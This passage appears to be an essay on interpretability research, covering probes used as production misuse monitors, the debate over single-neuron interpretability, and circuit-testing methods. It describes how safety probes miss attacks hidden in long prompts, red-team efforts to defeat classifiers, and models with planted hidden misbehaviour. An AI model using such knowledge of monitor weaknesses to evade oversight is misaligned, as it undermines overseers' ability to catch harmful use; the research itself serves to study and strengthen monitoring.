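Their production system puts a linear probe in front of a stronger classifier. The probe scores every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, whose final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's. On a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier design, which ran one large classifier on every exchange. In tests, the probe and classifier together also caught more harmful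 exchanges than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe by itself flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did.

The 0.05% measures how often the system refuses. We can't infer from it how many harmful exchanges got through, since nobody knows how many there were. The evidence on missed harmful exchanges comes from paid testers, who spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability. These are the company's own figures. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to flag cyber misuse in real time.

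The deployment results show that the activations contain information that predicts harmful content, but a model may not use such information, as with phrase boundaries in BERT. The results therefore don't support the description in Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" about a request.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with language models that judge the same prompts. The overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The margins of error are wide, so Kramár and colleagues call the probe comparable to the two larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of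 the cost. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network before scoring them, so it isn't linear. Hewitt and Liang had warned about this kind of flexibility, but it is acceptable in a detector as long as the probe still works on data unlike its training set.

Even an accurate probe needs a second stage because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so it would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

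### When the data or the model changes

The plain linear probe in the Gemini study missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks in very long ones. It was trained only on short prompts, and it averages its score over all tokens. If 20 tokens score 4 and 20 score −1, the average is 1.5 and the probe raises an alarm. If the number of tokens scoring −1 rises to 100,000, the average falls very close to −1 and the probe raises no alarm.

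Kramár and colleagues fixed this by taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. The selected probe missed only 3.0% of attacks in long prompts, even though it had also been trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Another design missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. No design was best on every kind of data, and prompts written to get past safeguards remained difficult for both probes and language models.

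*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues more generally that probes for malicious input fail to generalise. The plain probe's results support this, but the redesigned probe fixed at least some of the failures. Other recent results are mixed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of maths problems scored 63.0 on another set, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. A version that describes activations by comparing them with reference examples scored 75.3. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had mixed up which details in a text belonged together. On all six models compared, a probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, and it remained better when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material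 changed.

When a company updates a model, a probe trained on the old activations may not fit the new ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines how updates affect the threshold at which such a probe raises an alarm. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so its result on a ranking test doesn't change. But more of the harmless prompts now cross the old threshold, so the operator has to check the false-alarm rate after each update.

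### What the critics changed

Early critics led researchers to make weaker claims about what probes show. A paper that reports 97% accuracy must now also report the same probe's accuracy on a control, and a claim that the network uses the information needs evidence from an intervention. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. Unlike guided backpropagation, probing remained useful under the weaker claim, because it helps to know what information can be read from a network, whether or not the network uses it.

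The companies found a use for probes in which it hardly matters what information the network itself uses. This did not refute the critics, and the worry about shortcuts remains. A probe that has learned the typical wording of its training prompts will fail on other wording, much as a probe that memorises words fails to show any grammar.

The tool standard would have given researchers little reason to continue with probes in 2019, when probes were labelling parts of speech that ordinary software could already label. Probes became useful in practice once companies had to monitor enormous numbers of conversations at low cost. This is one favourable case, with the same weakness as the historical examples. Moreover, the companies adopted the technique rather than the findings about grammar.

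### The six questions

1. On null models, accuracy alone is misleading, since a probe found parts of speech almost as well in untrained layers as in trained ones. Selectivity did separate the two.

2. The prediction that a model depends on whatever a probe can read failed for phrase boundaries and held for parts of speech. A monitor makes a prediction about every new prompt, and testers can check it.

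3. Probes recovered a known answer in Anthropic's models with planted misbehaviour, separating bad behaviour from good almost perfectly. Experts' labels provide a more ordinary known answer for monitors.

4. Stricter tests shrank the effect of removing parts of speech but made the evidence for it better. Monitors did badly on their first tests with long prompts and well after the redesign.

5. Probes roughly match much larger language models at a tiny fraction of the cost, and the combination of the two is better still. They have themselves become a baseline, one that sparse autoencoders later failed to beat.

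6. As monitors, probes failed on long prompts for a reason that researchers understood and repaired without lowering the claim. As explanations of a network, they survived only because researchers did lower the claim, from what the network uses to what its activations contain.

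## Single neurons: an approach abandoned and taken up again

A probe combines the activations of many neurons, and its user doesn't need to know what any one of them does. Researchers who study single neurons hope that each does one recognisable job, which would let people read a network part by part. Much of the field gave up this hope around 2023. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence against it, some of which came from his own work.

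### The neuron for cats and cars

In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which treated neurons as the building blocks of image networks. They studied InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014, and reported that one neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in neurons that served another purpose, and that later neurons would recover it.

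Superposition would explain why a network does this. Astral Codex Ten points out that a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could know at most 1,000 concepts, and would use up many of those on details such as a dog's face. But if concepts overlap, studying the mixture in any one neuron would reveal very little, because the network could have combined its concepts in many other ways that worked almost as well.

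A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers treat the two as the same thing. Suppose that a dog makes neurons A and B output 1 and 1, and a car makes them output 1 and −1. Neuron A responds to both, so it is polysemantic. But this is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as concepts and the concepts don't interfere with each other. (A + B) / 2 gives the exact amount of "dog", and (A − B) / 2 gives the exact amount of "car". Each concept has its own direction across the two neurons, which a researcher who looks at A alone would miss.

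Some of the better evidence for superposition comes from another part of the network, the output layer. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. Such a model has to fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions. The researchers found that the models represent all the tokens, that the tokens' vectors overlap, and that the overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, as their theory of superposition predicts. This is good evidence about output layers, but it doesn't settle what the neurons do, because the tokens' vectors could overlap in the space that all layers share even if each neuron that writes to this space does only one job.

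### Scoring an explanation by simulation

In 2023 a team at OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata had started, tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. People could not check that many labels, so the team automated both the labelling and the scoring. For each neuron, a stronger language model read some texts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation. A simulator, also a language model, then used only the explanation to guess how active the neuron would be on each token. The score measured how well the guesses correlated with the real activations.

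Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "The dog chased its tail" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. A simulator given the explanation "dogs" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the real values. Given "tails", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.

Only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the team's most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

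Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list further reasons why researchers stopped focusing on single neurons: explanations of a neuron changed with the dataset, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Most researchers turned to directions across many neurons, and especially to sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers.

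But the 2023 score could be low because the neuron had no single meaning, because the explainer missed the meaning, or because the simulator made poor guesses from a good explanation. Cammarata gives an example of a missed meaning from his later work. His tools found a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions, but in those cases it was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The tools missed this because they looked only at the preceding text.

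### The neuron as a V-shape detector

Some researchers had gone on working with neurons. A group at Transluce, a research lab, improved automatic labels by generating varied descriptions of each neuron and training a model to pick the best. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (November 2025) that the neurons of language models are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They could therefore trace a computation through the neurons without first training a second model. Because a neuron may have several meanings, *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate it most into groups and writes a separate explanation for each group.

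Cammarata, now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published his essay re-examining neuron 4e:55 on 15 October 2026. Going back to pictures he had seen hundreds of times, he looked for a single common feature and saw that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

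He also rejects the old reading of the car circuit. Storing information in a combination of neurons is useful only if something later retrieves it, and he says no later neuron reads the supposed combination of dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new triggers from existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These first and last triggers seem unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron, but watching it train shows how one led to the other.

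The most informative experiment in the essay is on InceptionV1, because the two explanations predict different results there. If superposition is the explanation, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things in single neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If he is right, the messy neurons of 2020 were largely caused by one network's design. But this evidence rests on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret.

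### Poles, neurons and percentages

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons and found that about 70% had just one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood.

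A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron's output is either positive or very close to zero. Qwen3-32B uses gated neurons, whose activations can be large in either direction. Each gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. It passes one sum, the gate, through a function that maps strongly negative values to nearly zero, then multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate sum is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and if the other sum is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the model's running total, so the two poles change that total in opposite directions and can have different functions.

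Counting poles instead of neurons therefore makes a model look tidier. If 100 neurons each do one job at the positive end and an unrelated job at the negative end, all 200 poles have a single job even though every neuron has two.

| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Condition for success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | An automatic explanation predicts the activations well | About 1.7% |
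| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, in a random sample of 500 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

The figures for GPT-2 XL at least concern the same model with the same weights, so the whole difference must come from the tools and the definition. It is too large to be sampling error, since the margin for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points around 70%. But a neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test if its explanation predicts its weaker activations badly, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better tools until someone computes the 2023 score for the same 500 neurons with current models. Zvi thinks the essay is a solid contribution but makes the same complaint about reading the Qwen figure as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

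The result also depends on how weak an activation one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds, though more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says that the number changes with such choices and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication.

### Tests on other neurons

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output. Most neurons had either one mode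 of operation or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. In one of three tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American states" would probably pass too, and the error would show only on passages about other states, such as Utah.

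The simulation test is harder and resembles the one from 2023. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Unlike a correlation, this figure gives most weight to the activations that affect the network most. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, which would be difficult with a wrong description.

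Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like another cat-and-car neuron if judged only by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to do unrelated jobs on different occasions.

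*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model has to keep per token if loss may rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Following a large model's work on one token would therefore still mean reading an enormous number of neurons, even if each had a perfect label. Despite its title, the post doesn't test whether neurons have one meaning.

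### What the critics dispute

Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day the essay was published may be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". He was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he acknowledged that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Zvi quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine".

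In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

This is the most serious objection, because a person who wants to find a common thread usually can. Ball unintentionally illustrates the problem with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. A label found this way is worth little until it predicts something, such as that the neuron should respond to Parmesan but not to a German sports car. Cammarata's categories for Qwen3-32B make the problem worse, because none of them covers a pole with two unrelated functions. He counts a pole that nobody can explain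 as "not yet understood", so the audit can hardly produce evidence against his thesis.

Some of his examples do pass this kind of check. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both, though he could easily have found none.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, told readers to be cautious because the findings had not been peer reviewed. Cammarata would presumably agree, since the essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Reviewers might have insisted on a stricter definition, but they would not normally have relabelled the neurons themselves. Independent replication is a more useful check than peer review in this case, and Shone and Dunlap's results are a first step.

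Other critics accept that many neurons are readable but ask how much of the model's behaviour this explains. Head Topics reports Nanda's view that a full understanding must also cover how neurons connect into circuits. He has given the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan for world domination only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but someone reading them would have no warning of the plan. Cammarata answers that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they can be doing. He therefore expects mapping the whole network to be easier than searching for one concept, such as deception. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative.

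For safety, it matters whether labels help with behaviour that nobody has seen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that interpretability began as an attempt to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. A description based on ordinary text may reveal little about what a neuron does on a very unusual prompt.

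*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether neurons are useful. It tests neurons, chosen by their labels and effects, as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results partly support Jacob Hilton's older complaint that mechanistic interpretability rarely beats baselines at downstream tasks. But using neurons requires no training or labelled examples, which would matter when looking for a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it.

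### What result would settle it

The claim that most neurons have one main job needs a test that labellers could fail. Researchers could draw a random sample of neurons from several models and decide beforehand what counts as one job. Labellers would see half of each neuron's examples and write a description. Other people, who don't know where the descriptions came from, would use them to sort the remaining examples from near misses, at both weak and strong activations. The sample would also include random directions and false neurons made by combining examples from two real ones.

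Suppose the labellers find one job for 90% of the real poles. If they also find one for 85% of the random directions, the result mostly shows that they are good at finding common themes. If they find one for only 20% of the random directions, neurons are special, and Cammarata is right about the most important point. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. To show that the labels explain a model's behaviour, researchers would also have to replace many neurons at once with simulated ones and test how well the model still works.

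### A verdict on the tools

Dropping neurons in 2023 was a reasonable decision about what to pursue, because their scores were very low and sparse autoencoders were new and looked promising. But it was a mistake to treat the low scores as proof that the neurons had no simple meaning, since a weak explainer or simulator would also have produced low scores. To check for this, the team needed a positive control, the counterpart of a null model, in which there is something to find. They could have built neurons with a known job into a small model and scored them with the same tools. If those neurons had also scored badly, that would have shown that the tools were at fault.

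We can be more confident that a method is a dead end when someone can explain why it fails than when it has only scored poorly. Critics of guided backpropagation could explain why its maps looked right even on an untrained network, and a better computer would not have fixed that problem. Critics of studying single neurons had a plausible theory but no comparable demonstration in a real network.

Not every abandoned method is worth trying again. The single-neuron approach recovered because a few people kept studying neurons and language models became good enough to label them. A funder in 2023 could have prepared for this cheaply by paying a small group to repeat that year's test each time a better model came out.

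### The six questions

1. The null-model evidence is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, which is the right comparison for the claim. In two other mixture-of-experts models, however, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the tidiness there came from the sorting.

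2. Several risky predictions held. The descriptions were good enough for agents to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than 10 billion tokens of ordinary text did, and the Bengali did contain "pr" words.

3. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. This supports the usefulness of neurons more than the accuracy of individual labels, which a neuron with a planted job would test directly.

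4. Stricter tests have weakened the sparsity result without removing it. Goodfire's model kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen groups, but about 18% of its active neurons once inneratom-ai counted a group that is always on. Larger models do need a smaller share of their neurons, as the optimists would expect.

5. Neurons beat keyword search and usually lose to trained classifiers at detection. They match trained methods at steering and sparse autoencoders at sparsity, without any training of their own.

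6. Researchers have explained the failure of 2023 fairly well, as a result of weak tools and, for InceptionV1, of poor network design. But part of the recovery comes from a lower claim. Cammarata now counts poles where the 2023 team counted neurons, and he accepts a main job with offshoots where they demanded an explanation that predicts the activations.

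## Circuits: stricter tests of claimed mechanisms

Neel Nanda objected to Cammarata's essay that a correct label for every neuron would still leave out how the neurons work together. Researchers who propose a circuit try to explain this. They identify a small set of a model's parts, assign each a role, and claim that together the parts produce a particular behaviour. Since 2022, researchers have made the tests of such claims much stricter. Some gave up on circuits because of the results, while others decided to build models that are easier to explain.

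### A drink for Mary

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. The gap averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

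A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 heads, in seven groups, carry out roughly this procedure:

| Heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", draw on the first one and pass on its position |
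| Induction | Supply the same position by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | Draw on "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name-mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

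The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence but gave one head the activation it has on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let this change reach only one other part of the model. If the gap between the model's scores for the two names shrank sharply, the link between the two parts mattered. They then tested the heads' supposed roles separately. When they simulated a name-mover head drawing on a particular name, that name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

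When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the gap surprisingly shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They then found these backup heads, which is the kind of follow-up that Lakatos's criterion requires. They guess that GPT-2 developed the backups because it was trained with random parts switched off.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures for a circuit. One of them, faithfulness, measures whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. To test this, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original gap.

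But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the whole model. Its gap differed from the model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have preferred the smaller circuit, despite the missing heads.

Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. If someone removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the whole model, the two should suffer about equally. With F for the average gap between the names, C for the circuit and M for the whole model,

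incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the set of name movers and the circuit has no backup heads, removing K from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail while the model still works. This large difference shows that the circuit is missing something. The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed one group of heads at a time. But when they used a program to search for the worst K, the score reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap of 3.56. The smaller circuit did about as badly in this search. The worst sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what those heads had in common.

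Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that then removing the head itself would make a difference. They found such a set for each of the 26 heads, though for some heads the difference was only around 1% of the original gap.

The circuit also covers only the attention heads. In their experiments, the researchers left the layers of ordinary neurons between the layers of heads running. When they removed all of these neuron layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. The experiments therefore support the claim that these heads do most of the work of moving names when the rest of the model is intact. The circuit was still an unusually detailed account of a real language model, and researchers continue to use it as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)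 uses the task partly because its answers are single words and its findings could be compared with the circuit.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers a general test for claims of this kind. A claim that some part is irrelevant usually means that the part carries no information the task needs. Redwood argues that ordinary ablation, which sets the part's activation to zero or to an average, tests something else, because the part may never take such a value when the model runs normally. Causal scrubbing instead replaces the activation with one from another real input.

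Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C doesn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
2. For part A, draw another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and use the activation that A has on that input. If the hypothesis is right, the two activations mean the same thing. For part B, draw an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
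3. For part C, use its activation on any input at all.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into A and B. The hypothesis says that A uses only the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A can come from anywhere.
5. Let the network compute its answer from this patchwork and record the loss. Repeat with many inputs, and compare the average with the network's normal loss.

(The full procedure begins one step later in the network, at D, where any input with the same answer will do.)

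The hypothesis thus decides which swaps are harmless, and the test makes as many of them as it allows. Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the correct answers are assigned to the wrong inputs. If the normal loss is 0.2, the shuffled loss 4.2 and the scrubbed loss 1.0, the hypothesis recovers (4.2 − 1.0) / (4.2 − 0.2), or 80%.

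### What 86% means

The researchers first tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They believed two of its heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when they added an account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added an account of the third head, and 72% when they added both.

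The most detailed hypothesis got the lowest score because it permitted the most swaps. The percentage therefore doesn't measure what share of a mechanism someone has understood. The claim that "the answer depends on everything in the network" permits no swaps, so it would score 100% even though it explains nothing. Scores are comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally detailed.

A low score is easier to interpret. Redwood Research tested the usual account of induction heads, the heads that continue a repeated pattern, in a model with two layers. The account scored only 35%, so it left out a good deal. The researchers then revised it to let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one, allow information to arrive by additional routes, and include special cases for three heads in the earlier layer. The revised hypothesis scored 86%. Part of this rise is automatic, because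 the test no longer scrambles the added routes. But the changes were specific, and they made the simple account more accurate.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove a hypothesis. The test can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example, because both permit the same swaps. The score can also be too high. The negative name movers in GPT-2 Small lower the model's score for the right answer, so a hypothesis that leaves out these heads may seem to explain the whole performance. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change its score most. An incomplete hypothesis that scored well by luck would then score lower.

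Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the name circuit and causal scrubbing, later wrote beneath the post that its core contribution had been negative results. He said that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people described, and that the method gave "mediocre results" on the name circuit. His team stopped working on interpretability a few months afterwards. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Causal scrubbing was designed for the research standard, but his experience with it led him to recommend the tool standard, under which people who use a model's internals measure performance on downstream tasks.

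He also said that few researchers had adopted the method because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Someone replied that they had applied causal scrubbing to published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and that the explanations had held up quite well. The reply added that two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to puzzles set by Stephen Casper. All of these networks were toy models, so these results don't contradict Shlegeris, but they show that some explanations can pass the test.

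### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the explanation. An ordinary language model, which they call dense, uses almost every weight and can spread a concept over many neurons. They trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

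The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it to a fixed standard, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The program froze everything else at its average activation over all the training text. This is harsher than the 2022 ablation, which averaged over sentences with the same template and so preserved the information that a name belongs at this point. Averaging over all kinds of code removes such clues.

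The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The comparison is fair because both went through the same search and ablation. The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, since removing only their few parts severely damaged the model's performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

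A second circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two at the end of a list. Gao and colleagues found that it measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the model closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model wrongly closes only one.

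The researchers therefore predicted that long nested lists would fool the model, and they did. A comment containing stray opening brackets, placed before a flat list, also fooled it. The long lists fooled dense models of similar ability too. Someone who didn't know about the circuit might have guessed that long lists are harder, but probably not that stray brackets in a comment would matter, or that the errors would follow the strength of one signal inside the model so closely.

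These are the best examples. The team chose three tasks for detailed study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. Gao has written that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less readable than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), however, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights, or connections, in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of the dense models it used for comparison.

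The larger reservation is that Gao and colleagues built new models instead of explaining existing ones. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, and the researchers say such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope to study sparse models as simplified examples or connect them to ordinary models. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This suggests that the two models store some information in corresponding ways, but steering one signal falls far short of explaining the dense model's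 circuit.

### Zero on the strictest measures

Gao regards this work as one step in a series of increasingly strict tests. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he writes that researchers would test a feature's written explanation by replacing the feature's real activations with those the explanation predicts. The model should then work as well as before. They would test a circuit with causal scrubbing or a successor, again without any loss in performance. He says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures of this kind.

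He doesn't publish the scores. Redwood Research's results of 72% and 86% were well above zero, though on tiny models, so the claim probably means that no explanation of a realistic model fully passes such a test. On that reading, Gao and Shlegeris agree about the evidence but disagree about what to do next, since Shlegeris moved to other work while Gao carried on.

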